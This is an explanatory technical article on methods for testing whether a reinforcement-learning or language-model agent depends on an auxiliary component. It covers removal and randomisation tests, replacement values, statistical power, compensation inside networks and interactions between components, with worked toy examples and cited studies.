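# Ablation and randomised-action controls for testing whether an agent depends on an auxiliary component

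## What it means for an agent to depend on a component

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and reward. At each step, the agent receives a description of its situation, takes an action, and gets back a new situation and a number called the reward. The rule that turns situations into actions is the agent's policy. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent. One attempt at the task from start to finish is an episode, and the total reward in an episode is the return. Both the task and the policy involve chance, so a single return is a poor measure of how good an agent is. The usual measure is the average return, J. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) defines J as the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where each r is the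 reward at one step and γ is a discount factor that can make later rewards count for less. The paper sets γ to 1, so the rewards are added without discounting.

An auxiliary component is an added part that supplies an agent with signals, computation or actions, and that an experimenter could in principle switch off or replace. It may be a planner that searches through possible futures and proposes a move, a memory, a channel over which several agents exchange messages, a helper agent, or a culture of living neurons. Luo and colleagues study a language model whose tasks run longer than the text it can take in at once. Its auxiliary component is a set of files where it can write notes and read them later.

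When an agent with an auxiliary component performs well, the component may not be the reason. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes a candidate test task on which a coding agent worked for 41 turns without calling the tool under study, so the tool contributed nothing even though it was available throughout.

### Four questions in one

"Does the agent depend on the component?" can mean any of the following:

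- Does this trained agent use the component now?
- Does it use the information in the component's outputs, or does it only need some output to arrive?
- Did the agent need the component in order to learn?
- Could another agent, trained without the component, do as well?

Reliance is how much the performance of a particular trained agent, with one set of weights, depends on the component as the agent now uses it. Logs of calls give a one-sided check on reliance. As Jarmak points out, a tool that the agent never called cannot have informed its answer, but a call does not prove that the tool helped, since the agent may ignore the result.

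An agent can also react to a component without using the information in it. *ReplayLens* (2026) gives the example of an agent with a memory of past trials, in which each record holds an action's name and the score it achieved. If the agent picks action A, it may have added up the scores, favoured the name "A", or taken whichever action is in the first slot. All three rules can lead to the same choice with the memory intact and the same choice with no memory, so switching the memory on and off cannot separate them, but rearranging the records can.

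*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) draws the same distinction in a different way, in tests of which news outlets language-model agents cite. The tests included memories with political content and an irrelevant memory about a houseplant. Across six models, the houseplant memory produced no detectable change in any of five outcomes. Memories about outlet preferences, Republican identity and distrust of the media still shifted citations when compared with the houseplant memory, so the content of at least those memories mattered. With a suitable way of scrambling a component's outputs, an experimenter can similarly split a loss of performance into the effect of the outputs' content and the effect of their presence.

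Whether an agent needed a component to learn is a separate question from whether it uses the component now. A planner might help an agent early in training, then become unnecessary as the agent gradually absorbs the planner's choices into its own weights. An agent may also rely heavily on a component it never needed, because the component was available during training and was slightly easier to use than the alternative.

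Replaceability is how well another agent, trained with the same learning method, could do without the component, given enough training. It depends on the method and the task, so testing a single trained agent cannot determine it.

### Training, use and the table of controls

After training, an agent's weights usually stay fixed and it only acts, so an experimenter can set the component one way in training and another way in use. Let J(training, use) be the average return when the component is on, off or random in each phase, which gives nine combinations. "Random" means that the agent still receives outputs, but they are unrelated to the current situation.

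| | Used with component on | Used with component off | Used with component random |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained with component on** | J(on, on): the normal agent | J(on, off): removal test | J(on, random): randomisation test |
| **Trained with component off** | J(off, on): component added afterwards | J(off, off): retraining baseline | J(off, random): noise added afterwards |
| **Trained with component random** | J(random, on): real component swapped in afterwards | J(random, off): noise removed afterwards | J(random, random): random-component training |

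The cells in the top row test the same agent under different conditions. The removal test compares J(on, on) with J(on, off), the randomisation test compares J(on, on) with J(on, random), and both measure reliance. Each cell on the diagonal has a different agent because it requires a new training run. The gap between J(on, on) and J(off, off) therefore measures replaceability, provided that training ran long enough.

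Comparing J(on, off) with J(off, off) tests whether the component helped the agent to learn. Neither agent has the component at test time, and they differ only in whether they had it in training. Training with a random component adds a check on whether learning benefited from the real component or merely from having an extra input. The remaining four cells seldom serve as controls, because an agent that never trained with the real component has had no chance to learn what its outputs mean.

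Luo and colleagues' measurements fill several cells, with success rates in place of returns. The tasks were shopping, software repair, web research and machine-learning development. The component they tested was the agent's general memory files. In every condition, the agent still had one bounded file, where it records its state before its working text is cleared.

The full agent succeeded on 54.4% of tasks on average, while a fresh agent trained and tested with only the bounded file succeeded on 41.8%. Restricting the full agent to that file at test time reduced its success rate on the shopping tasks from 97.1% to zero, but on the other three kinds of task the restricted agent still succeeded more often than the freshly trained one.

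Luo and colleagues explain the zero on shopping by noting that the full agent kept trying to write to files it could no longer use, whereas the agent trained under the restriction had learned to pack its notes into the one permitted file. The zero thus reflects a habit of one trained agent and doesn't show that shopping requires the general files. On the other three kinds of task, training with the files seems to have improved the agent's performance even after the files were removed, which bears on the question about learning. That reading is only suggestive, because it rests on one training run per variant.

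They also altered the contents of the notes. When the agent's working text was first due for replacement, they copied the episode into three versions, with the notes left intact, emptied, or swapped for notes of matching length from a different task. Emptying the notes cut average success by 14.1 points and swapping them cut it by 11.5, so the agent evidently used what it had written.

### An invented example with two doors

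The answers can differ widely, as a made-up example shows. A reward of 1 is behind one of two doors, each equally likely. A helper is given the reward's location and signals "left" or "right". The agent can open a door immediately, check where the reward is first, which subtracts 0.2 from its reward, or wait and receive nothing.

Suppose the agent trains with the helper until it converges, meaning that further training no longer appreciably changes its average return. The agent then follows the signal and never looks, since looking would reduce its return by 0.2. So J(on, on) = 1.0.

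Now suppose we switch off the helper, so the agent receives a blank signal. This signal is out of distribution, meaning it is unlike the inputs the agent met in training, so training did not shape the agent's response to it. If the agent waits indefinitely for a signal, then J(on, off) = 0, a drop of 1.0.

If the helper instead signals by coin flip, the agent sees a familiar "left" or "right", follows it, and finds the reward half the time, so J(on, random) is 0.5, a drop of 0.5.

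The sensible options for a new agent trained without any helper are guessing, which earns 0.5 on average, and looking, which earns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The converged agent therefore looks, and J(off, off) = 0.8, a drop of 0.2. Because a coin-flip signal predicts nothing, an agent trained with one learns to ignore it and look, so J(random, random) = 0.8 as well.

The helper is thus worth 1.0, 0.5 or 0.2, depending on the comparison. This agent loses 1.0 if the helper stops sending signals, and 0.5 if the signals continue but no longer carry information. A designer deciding whether to build the helper at all should use the 0.2, and should check that the comparison agent has finished learning, because an agent that has not yet learned to look will make the helper seem more valuable than it is.

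The replaceability gap can also change while the losses under removal and randomisation stay the same. If the penalty for looking is c instead of 0.2, the retrained agent earns the larger of 1 − c and 0.5, so the replaceability gap is c, up to a ceiling of 0.5. At c = 0.01, the helper is almost worthless to the designer. The agent trained with the helper still follows it to avoid the 0.01 penalty, and still loses 1.0 under removal and 0.5 under randomisation.

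The drop of 1.0 also depends partly on how the agent happens to respond to a blank. A second agent that responded by opening a door at random would lose 0.5 when the helper was removed, and a third that responded by looking would lose 0.2. All three agents behave identically and earn 1.0 when the helper works, so an observer could not tell them apart by their ordinary performance.

### Model reliance and algorithm reliance

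Statisticians face the same ambiguity with a prediction model's input variables. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) distinguishes two measures that are both called "variable importance".

Model reliance concerns one fixed model f. Let e_orig be its average loss, or prediction error, on ordinary data. Let e_switch be its average loss when the variable of interest comes from a different, independently drawn case, so that it keeps its usual spread of values but carries no information about the outcome. Then

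MR(f) = e_switch(f) / e_orig(f).

A value of 2 means that scrambling the variable doubles the model's loss, and a value of 1 means that the model does not rely on the variable. Values below 1 are possible, for instance when a model's predictions rise with a variable that actually lowers the outcome, because scrambling that variable reduces the loss.

Algorithm reliance compares the losses of two models produced by the same fitting procedure, one fitted with the variable and one without it. Fisher and colleagues object to treating this comparison as a measure of how much either model relies on the variable. The result depends on both models, so it describes the procedure that produced them.

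For agents, model reliance corresponds to the randomisation test, which scrambles the input to one agent, and algorithm reliance corresponds to the comparison with the retraining baseline. In the two-door case, the gap of 0.2 does not measure either agent's reliance on the helper. The agent trained without the helper has none to rely on, and the agent trained with it loses 0.5 when the signals become noise.

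Fisher and colleagues note that the difference e_switch − e_orig can replace the ratio, and it is often the safer choice for agents. If loss means the shortfall from a perfect return of 1, the agent behind the two doors has a normal loss of zero, so the ratio is undefined. Agents also differ from prediction models, which handle each case separately. An agent's bad action changes what it sees next, so a scrambled signal early in an episode can lead it into situations it never met in training.

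Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, make a similar distinction between three procedures: shuffling a variable and feeding it to the existing model, shuffling it and fitting a new model, and leaving it out and fitting a new model. These correspond to J(on, random), J(random, random) and J(off, off). They criticise the first procedure because it creates impossible cases when variables are related. If pregnancy status is shuffled independently of sex, for example, the model must make predictions for pregnant men, who were absent from its training data. A measure of reliance based on such cases partly reflects how the model extrapolates.

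Fisher and colleagues define a conditional version of model reliance that scrambles a variable only among cases that match on every other variable, which isolates the information that only that variable supplies. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) shows that a common way of computing the conditional version can still produce points outside the range of the real data, and proposes a transformation that keeps the scrambled values inside it.

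Fisher and colleagues argue that equally good models can rely on a variable to different degrees. They define a Rashomon set as the models whose loss is within a small tolerance ε of a reference model's, and report the lowest and highest reliance on the variable in that set. An analyst can drop the variable with little increase in loss if the highest reliance is low, whereas a high minimum means that every good model must use it.

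In the two-door task, how dispensable the helper is depends on how much return the designer will give up. An agent that looks for itself with probability p and otherwise follows the helper earns 1 − 0.2p with the real helper and 0.5 + 0.3p with a random one, so its randomisation drop is 0.5 × (1 − p). With a tolerance of 0.2, the set of good agents includes both p = 0, which loses 0.5 when the helper is randomised, and p = 1, which loses nothing. With a tolerance near zero, only agents close to p = 0 remain, and all of them depend on the signals.

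There is some evidence that trained policies vary in this way. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained several neural networks to imitate the same expert, changing only the random starting point. They used a formal verification tool to trace every situation each policy could reach and found policies that behaved identically in all of them. Yet the importance rankings of the input features differed among some of these policies. The importance scores measured the effect of tiny changes in the inputs, which is a weaker notion of importance than a drop in return, and the networks learned by imitation rather than from reward. The differences still had a practical effect, because groups of such policies acting together could be more robust than single ones when the environment changed.

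### Seeds, intervals and claims of no difference

Every J is an estimate. Part of the uncertainty comes from testing on a limited number of episodes. Another part comes from training itself, which depends on random starting weights and random exploration. A number called the seed fixes that randomness, and separate seeds give independent runs that can end in noticeably different agents. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, write the variance of one run's score as σ² + v, where σ² is the variance between runs and v is the noise from a finite test. With n runs per method, the variance of the difference between two methods A and B is

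(σ_A² + v_A)/n + (σ_B² + v_B)/n.

More testing shrinks v, but reducing the contribution of σ² requires more training runs. The formula was written for classifiers, but its structure also applies to average return if episodes replace test items.

The number of test episodes and training runs an experimenter needs depends on the question. Many test episodes with one agent are enough to test whether that agent relies on the component. Testing whether the component is replaceable takes multiple training runs, because replaceability is a claim about the learning method. Each retrained agent then counts as one observation, even if it is tested for ten thousand episodes.

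A confidence interval expresses the remaining uncertainty as a range. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) compared two variants of one reinforcement learning algorithm that add exploration noise differently. Five seeds per variant were too few to detect the difference between them, and the result was not significant. With ten seeds each, the mean scores were 3690 and 5323, and the confidence interval for the difference ran from 732 to 2612.

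Failing to find a drop does not establish that there is none. This matters most when researchers hope to show that a component makes no difference. For example, the houseplant memory changed the inclusion of left-leaning outlets by −2.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −7.3 to 2.0, which is compatible with both no effect and a fall of seven points.

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that there is no meaningful difference. Before the experiment, the experimenter fixes a margin δ below which a difference would be too small to matter in practice. At the usual 5% error level, the test supports equivalence only if the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −δ and δ. With an illustrative margin of five points, the result for left-leaning outlets would fail the test, while the result for citation of misinformation, a change of 0.0 with a 95% interval from −3.0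 to 3.0, would pass.

Showing equivalence takes many runs, but according to Knopov and Shvai, claims that two training methods perform equally well often rest on two or three runs of each. In one published comparison they re-examined, two runs per method gave about a 3% chance of establishing equivalence within the chosen margin. An 80% chance would have required about twelve runs per method, even if the two methods were exactly equal.

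## Removing the component from a trained agent

In the removal test, the experimenter freezes the agent's weights, runs a set of episodes with the component on, runs the same episodes with it off, and subtracts the second average return from the first. Both runs of an episode start from the same situation and, where the simulator allows it, use the same random numbers. They usually diverge after a few steps because different actions lead to different situations. Starting them identically still removes much of the noise caused by some episodes being harder than others, provided the analysis uses the difference within each episode.

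Only the component should differ between the two runs. Jarmak warns that if the prompt or the computing budget changes too, the difference between the runs measures the combined effect of all the changes. This is hard to avoid in agents built on language models. Deleting a written skill from the prompt also shortens the prompt, and replacing several agents with one usually cuts the number of model calls.

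Jarmak also recommends leaving out tasks in which the agent never used the component, under a rule that the experimenter fixes before seeing the results. The filtered figure measures the component's effect where the agent used it, rather than its average effect over all tasks. For example, if removing a planner lowers the score by 0.5 in the one episode in ten where the agent consults it, the average drop over all episodes is 0.05.

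### What the agent receives when the component is "off"

A network that takes the component's output as an input still needs a value there after the component is removed. The simplest choice is zero, which assumes that the network treats zero as meaning the component is absent. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of which parts of a language model perform which tasks, notes that there is no reason to expect this, because zero is an arbitrary value to the model.

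Suppose a component always outputs c = 1, and the agent moves forward whenever 2c − 1 is positive. The output carries no information because it never varies. But setting it to zero makes 2c − 1 negative, so the agent stands still and loses its whole return.

Zeroing can also fail to remove a signal. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place replacement values on a scale λ, for signals that distinguish two cases. On this scale +1 is the normal signal, 0 is the neutral midpoint and −1 is the signal for the opposite case. If m is the midpoint between the two signals and Δ is the opposite signal minus the normal one, a replacement value v has the dose

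λ = 2(m − v)/Δ.

If a signal is 6 for "true" and 2 for "false", then m = 4. For a true statement, Δ = −4 and zeroing gives λ = −2, which is twice as far as a full reversal. For a false statement, Δ = 4 and zeroing gives λ = +2, which doubles the signal instead of removing it.

Replacing the component's output with its average avoids the first problem. In the example with c = 1, the average is also 1, so nothing changes. This assumes the agent can interpret the average. If a component outputs −1 for "left" and +1 for "right", its average is 0, which the agent may never have received.

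*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) compared replacing parts of language models with zeros and with averages while cutting the models down to the parts needed for one task. With zeros, the reduced model had to keep more parts to perform well. The paper's explanation is that zeroing even an irrelevant part can push later, relevant parts out of distribution.

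A third option is to replace the component's output with a value that indicated "no signal" during training, which requires running some of the training without the component. If the helper in the two-door task had been silent in some training episodes, the agent would have learned to look for itself when the signal was blank. J(on, off) would then be 0.8, and the removal drop would be 0.2 instead of 1.0. However, this smaller drop would be measured on a different agent, one that had practised working without the helper.

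The experimenter can also delete the interface through which the agent receives the component's output. This assumes that the agent can still function without it. MuZero, a game-playing system that searches ahead before each move, can do so because its policy network can choose moves with the search switched off. For a language-model agent, the experimenter can remove a tool along with its instructions. If the instructions remain, the agent may waste effort calling a tool that no longer exists, much as Luo and colleagues' agent kept trying to write to forbidden files.

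### An early test of a robot's memory

The choice between zero and the average came up in reinforcement learning in *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2019), which studied agents controlling two simulated robot arms, Fetch and Jaco. Each agent had to reach a target that it saw through a camera. It had a recurrent memory, a set of numbers that the network updates at each step and carries to the next. Some agents trained with the simulator's standard visuals, and others with visuals that varied at every step, with new colours and textures on everything except the target. Half the agents of each kind also received readings from the robot's joints.

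To test whether the agents used the memory, Dai and colleagues fixed it at its average value from normal operation. They did not set it to zero because the network might have learned to treat the memory as a constant offset. Zeroing it would then shift the inputs to later layers and lower performance even if the agents were not using the memory to remember anything.

| Robot | Joint readings | Visuals in training | Success, memory working | Success, memory constant | Drop (points) |
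|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch | No | Standard | 100.0% | 98.8% | 1.2 |
| Fetch | Yes | Standard | 100.0% | 99.0% | 1.0 |
| Fetch | No | Varied | 98.3% | 65.8% | 32.5 |
| Fetch | Yes | Varied | 99.7% | 83.8% | 15.9 |
| Jaco | No | Standard | 99.5% | 91.9% | 7.6 |
| Jaco | Yes | Standard | 99.5% | 94.3% | 5.2 |
| Jaco | No | Varied | 65.0% | 42.2% | 22.8 |
| Jaco | Yes | Varied | 99.1% | 74.6% | 24.5 |

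The smallest drop among agents that trained with varied visuals is about twice the largest drop among the others, across five seeds per row. This is fair evidence that varied visuals led the agents to rely more on memory. The exact sizes of the drops are less certain, because the tests used the standard visuals, which suited one group better, and because the Jaco agent with varied visuals and no joint readings was already failing a third of the time with its memory intact. An average over many memory states may also be a state that the network never produces, so some of each drop could come from an unfamiliar input.

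In the same study, Dai and colleagues also reset the recurrent layer's weights to their random starting values, which could equally be described as removing the memory. Nearly all the agents still performed well. An untrained recurrent layer still retains some information about earlier inputs, so an agent can depend on having a memory without depending on the memory's trained weights. These results also don't establish that the task requires a memory, because every agent in the study trained with one.

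### Searching for the least harmful value

Ablation means disabling part of a system to see what changes. An experimenter can ablate a component by replacing its output with a constant, such as zero or the output's average. The experimenter can also search for the constant that reduces the agent's performance least. Li and Janson (2024) call this optimal ablation in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*.

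The damage from replacing a component's value can be divided into two parts. Deletion is the loss of information that the original value carried. Spoofing is the effect of information that the replacement adds, which may make the model treat one input as another or push it into a state it never reached in training. Only the damage from deletion measures what the component contributed.

Optimal ablation fixes the component's value at

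a* = the constant a that minimises the average loss of the altered model,

where loss measures the distance from the intact model's own predictions. No replacement that ignores the current input can do better than a*. If the replacement is random, its expected loss is an average of the losses for the individual constants, and an average cannot be lower than its lowest member. Any extra loss under another method is therefore due to spoofing.

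Li and Janson compared optimal ablation with zeroing, averaging and resampling, which inserts the component's value from another randomly chosen input. They used GPT-2-small, an early language model, which had to complete sentences with the right person's name. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zeroing, 33.0% of that under averaging and 17.7% of that under resampling. Most of a typical component's apparent importance under the other three methods therefore came from the choice of replacement.

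For an agent, the equivalent is to find the constant output that gives the highest average return. The search should use different episodes from the final measurement, or the chosen constant will look better than it is. In the two-door task, the agent earns 0 with a constant blank and 0.5 with a constant "left" or "right", so the drop is 0.5 with the best constant and 1.0 with the blank. Some spoofing remains, because the agent still acts on a "left" that carries no information. Li and Janson acknowledge this limit, since there may be no value that the network treats as "no information".

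Their proof also needs adjusting for tasks with many steps. The same argument shows that some fixed sequence of outputs does at least as well as any random sequence unrelated to the episode, but not that repeating the same output at every step does. For example, a robot stuck in a corner might escape if its input changes now and then, even if the changes are meaningless.

### A team with its messages set to zero

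Hill, Koh and Jishnuanandh (2025), in *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts*, applied the removal test to messages between two agents. The agents moved on a 6 × 6 grid and succeeded when they stood on two different goals. At each step, each agent sent the other a single bit, whose meaning the pair had to work out in training. After training, the researchers replaced every message with 0.

When both agents could see the whole grid, success fell from 89.4% to 88.6%, and the average number of steps rose from 4.39 to 4.43. When they could see only nearby cells, success fell from 31.89% to 30.26%. Hill and colleagues take the first result as confirmation that the agents actively use the messages. They also conclude that communication matters more when the agents see less.

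They give no number of test episodes, no number of seeds and no confidence intervals, so a reader can only work out how much testing the conclusion would need. If episodes are independent, the standard error of a difference between two success rates p and q, with n episodes in each condition, is

√[(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q))/n].

With 1,000 episodes per condition, the 95% interval for the drop would run from about −1.9 to 3.5 percentage points under full observation and from about −2.4 to 5.7 under partial observation, so both intervals would include zero. For the drops to be significant at the 5% level, the team would have needed about 11,800 episodes per condition under full observation and 6,200 under partial observation. Using the same starting positions in both conditions could reduce those numbers. Showing that the drop in percentage points is larger under partial observation would take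 about 35,000 episodes per condition.

The reported figures therefore neither support nor refute the conclusion that the agents use the messages. Even a precisely measured drop in performance would apply only to the team tested.

Using 0 as the "off" value causes a separate problem. It was one of the two messages the agents had learned to send, so the test kept a working signal and held its content constant. If the agents already sent 0 most of the time, the test changed little. If 0 had come to mean "I am going to the first goal", the constant message was sometimes false. Since there are only two possible constants, it would be easy to test the team with all zeros and with all ones and use the higher success rate.

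Hill and colleagues also found evidence that messages and actions are related. One agent moved up 13.54% of the time after receiving a 0 and 4.53% after a 1. But both agents saw the whole grid in this setting, so the layout could have determined both the sender's message and the receiver's move. Flipping the bit while keeping the situation the same would show whether the message itself changes the action. This test can detect whether an agent uses the messages even when the effect on success is too small to measure.

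The study also includes teams that trained without messages, on a 10 × 10 grid with a shorter field of view. Their success rate was 0.0%, against 30.8% for teams with one-bit messages, which Hill and colleagues take as a sign that the task requires communication. However, two agents moving at random should succeed in roughly 3% of episodes, since they have about 10,000 joint positions, two of which count as success, and 200 steps in which to reach one. The silent teams seem to have learned behaviour worse than random movement, so their failure is little evidence of how well a competent silent team could do.

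### When another part takes over

The drop in performance after removal can overstate the value of a component's information, as it does with the blank signal in the two-door task. The drop can also be small even when the intact agent relies heavily on the component, because other parts compensate once it is removed. The best evidence for this compensation comes from the internal components of language models.

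In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter language model completing 1,209 factual prompts. Each layer in turn adds its output to a running total, and the final total determines the score of every possible next word. The researchers measured each layer's direct contribution to the score of the model's preferred word. They then replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured how far the score fell.

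For most layers and prompts, removing a layer lowered the preferred word's score by less than the layer's direct contribution. The fall would be expected to be at least as large, since removing a layer should also disrupt the layers after it. Two changes in later layers accounted for the difference. Some attention layers, which move information between words, contributed more than before, and some late layers that normally lower the preferred word's score lowered it less once it had less support. At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

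The network compensated with fixed weights, so compensation doesn't require new learning. It also doesn't require dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network, because McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without it. Earlier researchers had suggested dropout as the cause.

Ahmad and colleagues question whether the network is reacting to damage at all. They varied the strength of a key internal signal in four language models that were judging statements true or false, and measured how the contribution E of each of 81 downstream units changed. For 68 of them, a straight line fitted well:

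E(λ) = own + γλ,

where λ is the strength of the signal and γ is the unit's fixed response to it. A unit with negative γ is a counterweight, which opposes the signal more as the signal grows. Weakening the signal releases that opposition, and the result looks like repair. A true backup that switched on only after a failure would instead stay flat and then rise. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the responses at intermediate strengths reasonably well, which supports the counterweight account, at least for this one task.

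*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten attention heads, the small units that make up an attention layer, one by one from another model, Pythia-410M. As it removed more heads, backup heads contributed more, and the effect of the heads that normally suppress the answer fell almost to zero. Both changes that McGrath and colleagues described therefore occurred together. How much a network compensates can depend on how much of it the experimenter has already removed.

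Agents can also compensate for a missing component because they act over many steps. A robot that loses its map may turn around and look, and still reach its goal in time. The small drop in return is then a correct estimate of what the agent would lose if the map failed, but it does not show that the agent made no use of the map when it was available. Path length, time taken and the choice of actions can all reveal a change in behaviour even when the return barely changes.

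A more direct check is to disable the suspected backup as well. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) did this with the 144 attention heads of GPT-2-small, eight of which were already known to be backups for the name-completion task. It scored each ranking of the heads by the chance that a random backup head ranks above a random other head, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Ranking heads by the damage caused by removing each one alone from the intact model scored 0.60. Ranking them by how much that damage grew once the three main heads were removed scored 0.94.

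### Why one removal at a time can mislead

Suppose an agent has two components, A and B, and earns a return of 1 with both and 0 with neither. Its returns with only A or only B depend on how the two work together.

| How A and B work together | Only A on | Only B on | Drop from removing A | Drop from removing B | Drop from removing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
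| Each adds half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both are necessary | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose component A is a map and component B is a memory of the route, and the agent can navigate with either. An experimenter who removes them one at a time finds no drop in performance and may discard both, which makes the agent fail completely. Now suppose A locates a key and B locates the door it opens, so the agent needs both. Removing either one lowers performance from 1 to 0, so the two drops add up to 2, which is more than the agent's total performance.

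The missing information is the interaction between the components:

I = J(both) − J(only A) − J(only B) + J(neither).

The values from top to bottom are −1, 0 and +1. A negative value means the components overlap, and a positive value means they depend on each other.

Researchers often use Shapley values to divide credit among components. A component's Shapley value is the return it adds, averaged over every order in which the components could join the agent. Here A and B each get 0.5 in all three rows, so Shapley values alone cannot distinguish redundant components from components that depend on each other. Comparing each value with the drop in return when only that component is removed can distinguish them. *ModelLens* (2026) used this comparison on a system that predicts which AI model will suit a given dataset. It found that a model's name and its written description overlapped, since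 each was valuable alone but added less when the other was present.

Positive interactions appear to be common in agents built on language models. In *YouRA*, Woo, Lee and Huang (2026) removed four components one at a time from an agent that does machine-learning research and writes papers about it. The components were a persistent record of the project, a separate controller, access to outside tools, and a procedure for learning from failures. AI judges scored the papers from 1 to 10. Every removal lowered the overall score significantly across ten tasks and three underlying models, but the differences between the drops were too uncertain to rank the components.

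Woo and colleagues' scores suggest that the components' contributions are not separable, although the paper describes them that way. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the full agent scored 4.20, and removing each of the four components in turn lowered the score by 1.32, 1.82, 1.37 and 1.12. These drops add up to 5.63, but the lowest possible score is 1, so the agent had only 3.20 to lose. The components therefore depend on each other. This is unsurprising, because the controller decides what to do next by reading the project record and the notes on past failures, so removing the record also deprives the controller of much of its input.

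When an agent has few components, testing every combination shows how each component's effect depends on the others. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 2⁵ = 32 combinations of five parts of a language-model agent. It found 183 violations of submodularity, the rule that a component should add no more to a larger set than to a smaller set within it. If this rule holds, adding whichever component helps most at each step is a fairly safe way to build an agent. Otherwise, this method can miss a valuable pair because one component looks useless without the other.

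Testing every combination of ten components would require 1,024 versions of the agent, each run for enough episodes to give a usable estimate. Removing each component and each pair takes only 56 versions, including the intact agent, and would expose the overlap between the map and the memory. It would miss overlap among three components if any one of them can replace the other two, because one always remains. Removing all the suspected substitutes together tests for that case.

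## Randomising the component's outputs in a trained agent

The randomisation test compares J(on, on) with J(on, random). The agent still receives outputs, but they no longer depend on the current situation. Random outputs, unlike blank ones, still look like something the component would send, so a drop in return is better evidence that the agent was using the information than a drop caused by blanking.

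This test applies the idea of model reliance to an agent. However, a component's outputs arrive in sequence and often follow a pattern over time, and disrupting that pattern can harm the agent's performance for reasons that have little to do with lost information.

### Ways of scrambling

A hypothetical warehouse robot has an alarm that sounds when people are near. In a typical episode of 1,000 steps, the alarm sounds on 20 steps, in two runs of ten. The robot stops during each run and takes five more steps to get moving again, so it loses 30 steps in all.

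The crudest replacement samples uniformly from all possible outputs. The alarm would then sound on about half the steps, and the robot would hardly move. Most of the drop in return would come from an alarm rate that the robot never encountered in training.

Drawing outputs at the component's own frequencies corrects the alarm rate. The alarm again sounds on about 20 steps, but mostly one at a time. Each isolated alarm makes the robot wait for one step and spend five restarting, so it now loses nearly 120 steps.

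An experimenter can also record the outputs in an intact episode, then rerun the same episode with those outputs in random order. This keeps the exact number of alarms but breaks up runs of consecutive alarms. It can also fail to remove information. If a helper outputs "left" at every step of an episode, the shuffled outputs are the same as the originals.

Replaying the outputs of a different episode keeps the runs intact. The robot still loses its usual 30 steps, but at the wrong moments, and any further loss comes from failing to stop when people are near. In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, Wu and Xiao (2026) studied how pairs of agents develop a code and used a version of this method called a yoked control. They replaced a message with one the same agent had sent at the same time step of another episode. This preserves how often each message occurs at each step, including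 how often the agent stays silent.

| Replacement | Overall frequencies | Frequencies at each time step | Order | Link to the current episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random outputs | Lost | Lost | Lost | Broken |
| Draws at the component's own frequencies | Kept | Lost | Lost | Broken |
| Shuffling within the episode | Kept exactly | Lost | Lost | Partly kept |
| Replay of a whole other episode | Kept on average | Kept on average | Kept | Broken, except for what all episodes share |

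Replay is usually the best default because it breaks the link between the component's outputs and the situation with the fewest other changes. However, it preserves anything the outputs have in common across all episodes, such as a first move that a planner always proposes. Some recordings will also fit the new episode by chance. In the two-door task, half of the recordings come from episodes with the reward behind the same door, so the experimenter should replay several recordings per test episode and average the results.

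### Splitting the removal drop

The randomisation test also helps to interpret the removal test. Adding and subtracting J(on, random) splits the removal drop into two parts:

J(on, on) − J(on, off) = [J(on, on) − J(on, random)] + [J(on, random) − J(on, off)].

The first bracket is the content effect, the loss from replacing informative outputs with uninformative ones. The second is the presence effect, the further loss when the uninformative outputs stop too. The equation holds for any kind of scrambling, but the size of each effect depends on the kind used. Uniform noise in the warehouse would produce a very large content effect, mostly because of false alarms.

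In the two-door task, removing the helper lowers performance by 1.0. This drop is the sum of a content effect of 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5 and a presence effect of 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. Half of the helper's apparent value therefore comes from the agent's habit of waiting for a signal, whatever the signal is.

The split comes out differently for the example's other two agents:

| Response to a blank | J(on, off) | Removal drop | Content effect | Presence effect |
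|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Opens a door at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Looks first | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.3 |

The content effect is the same for all three agents, because none of them receives a blank in the randomisation test. The third agent's presence effect is negative, which means that it does worse with a random signal than with no signal. When the signal is blank, the agent looks for itself, but it follows a coin-flip signal because that seems genuine. The removal test alone would suggest that this agent hardly needs the helper, but it would lose half its return if the helper started sending random signals.

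Wu and Xiao's measurements allow the same split for a real pair of networks. Each agent had a private state that its partner needed to know. At each step, an agent could send one of six symbols or stay silent, and it received an echo of its last message. Wu and Xiao made the echo differ from the message the sender had intended, waited for the sender's next message, and altered only the copy that reached the partner.

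The true message raised the partner's accuracy about the sender's state by 7.54 percentage points compared with silence (95% interval 2.50 to 12.58, ten pairs) and by 7.90 points compared with a replayed message (2.92 to 12.88). Both figures subtract the message's effect in episodes without a faulty echo. The content effect is therefore 7.90 points and the presence effect is 7.54 − 7.90 = −0.36 points, so essentially all of the message's benefit came from its information about the current episode.

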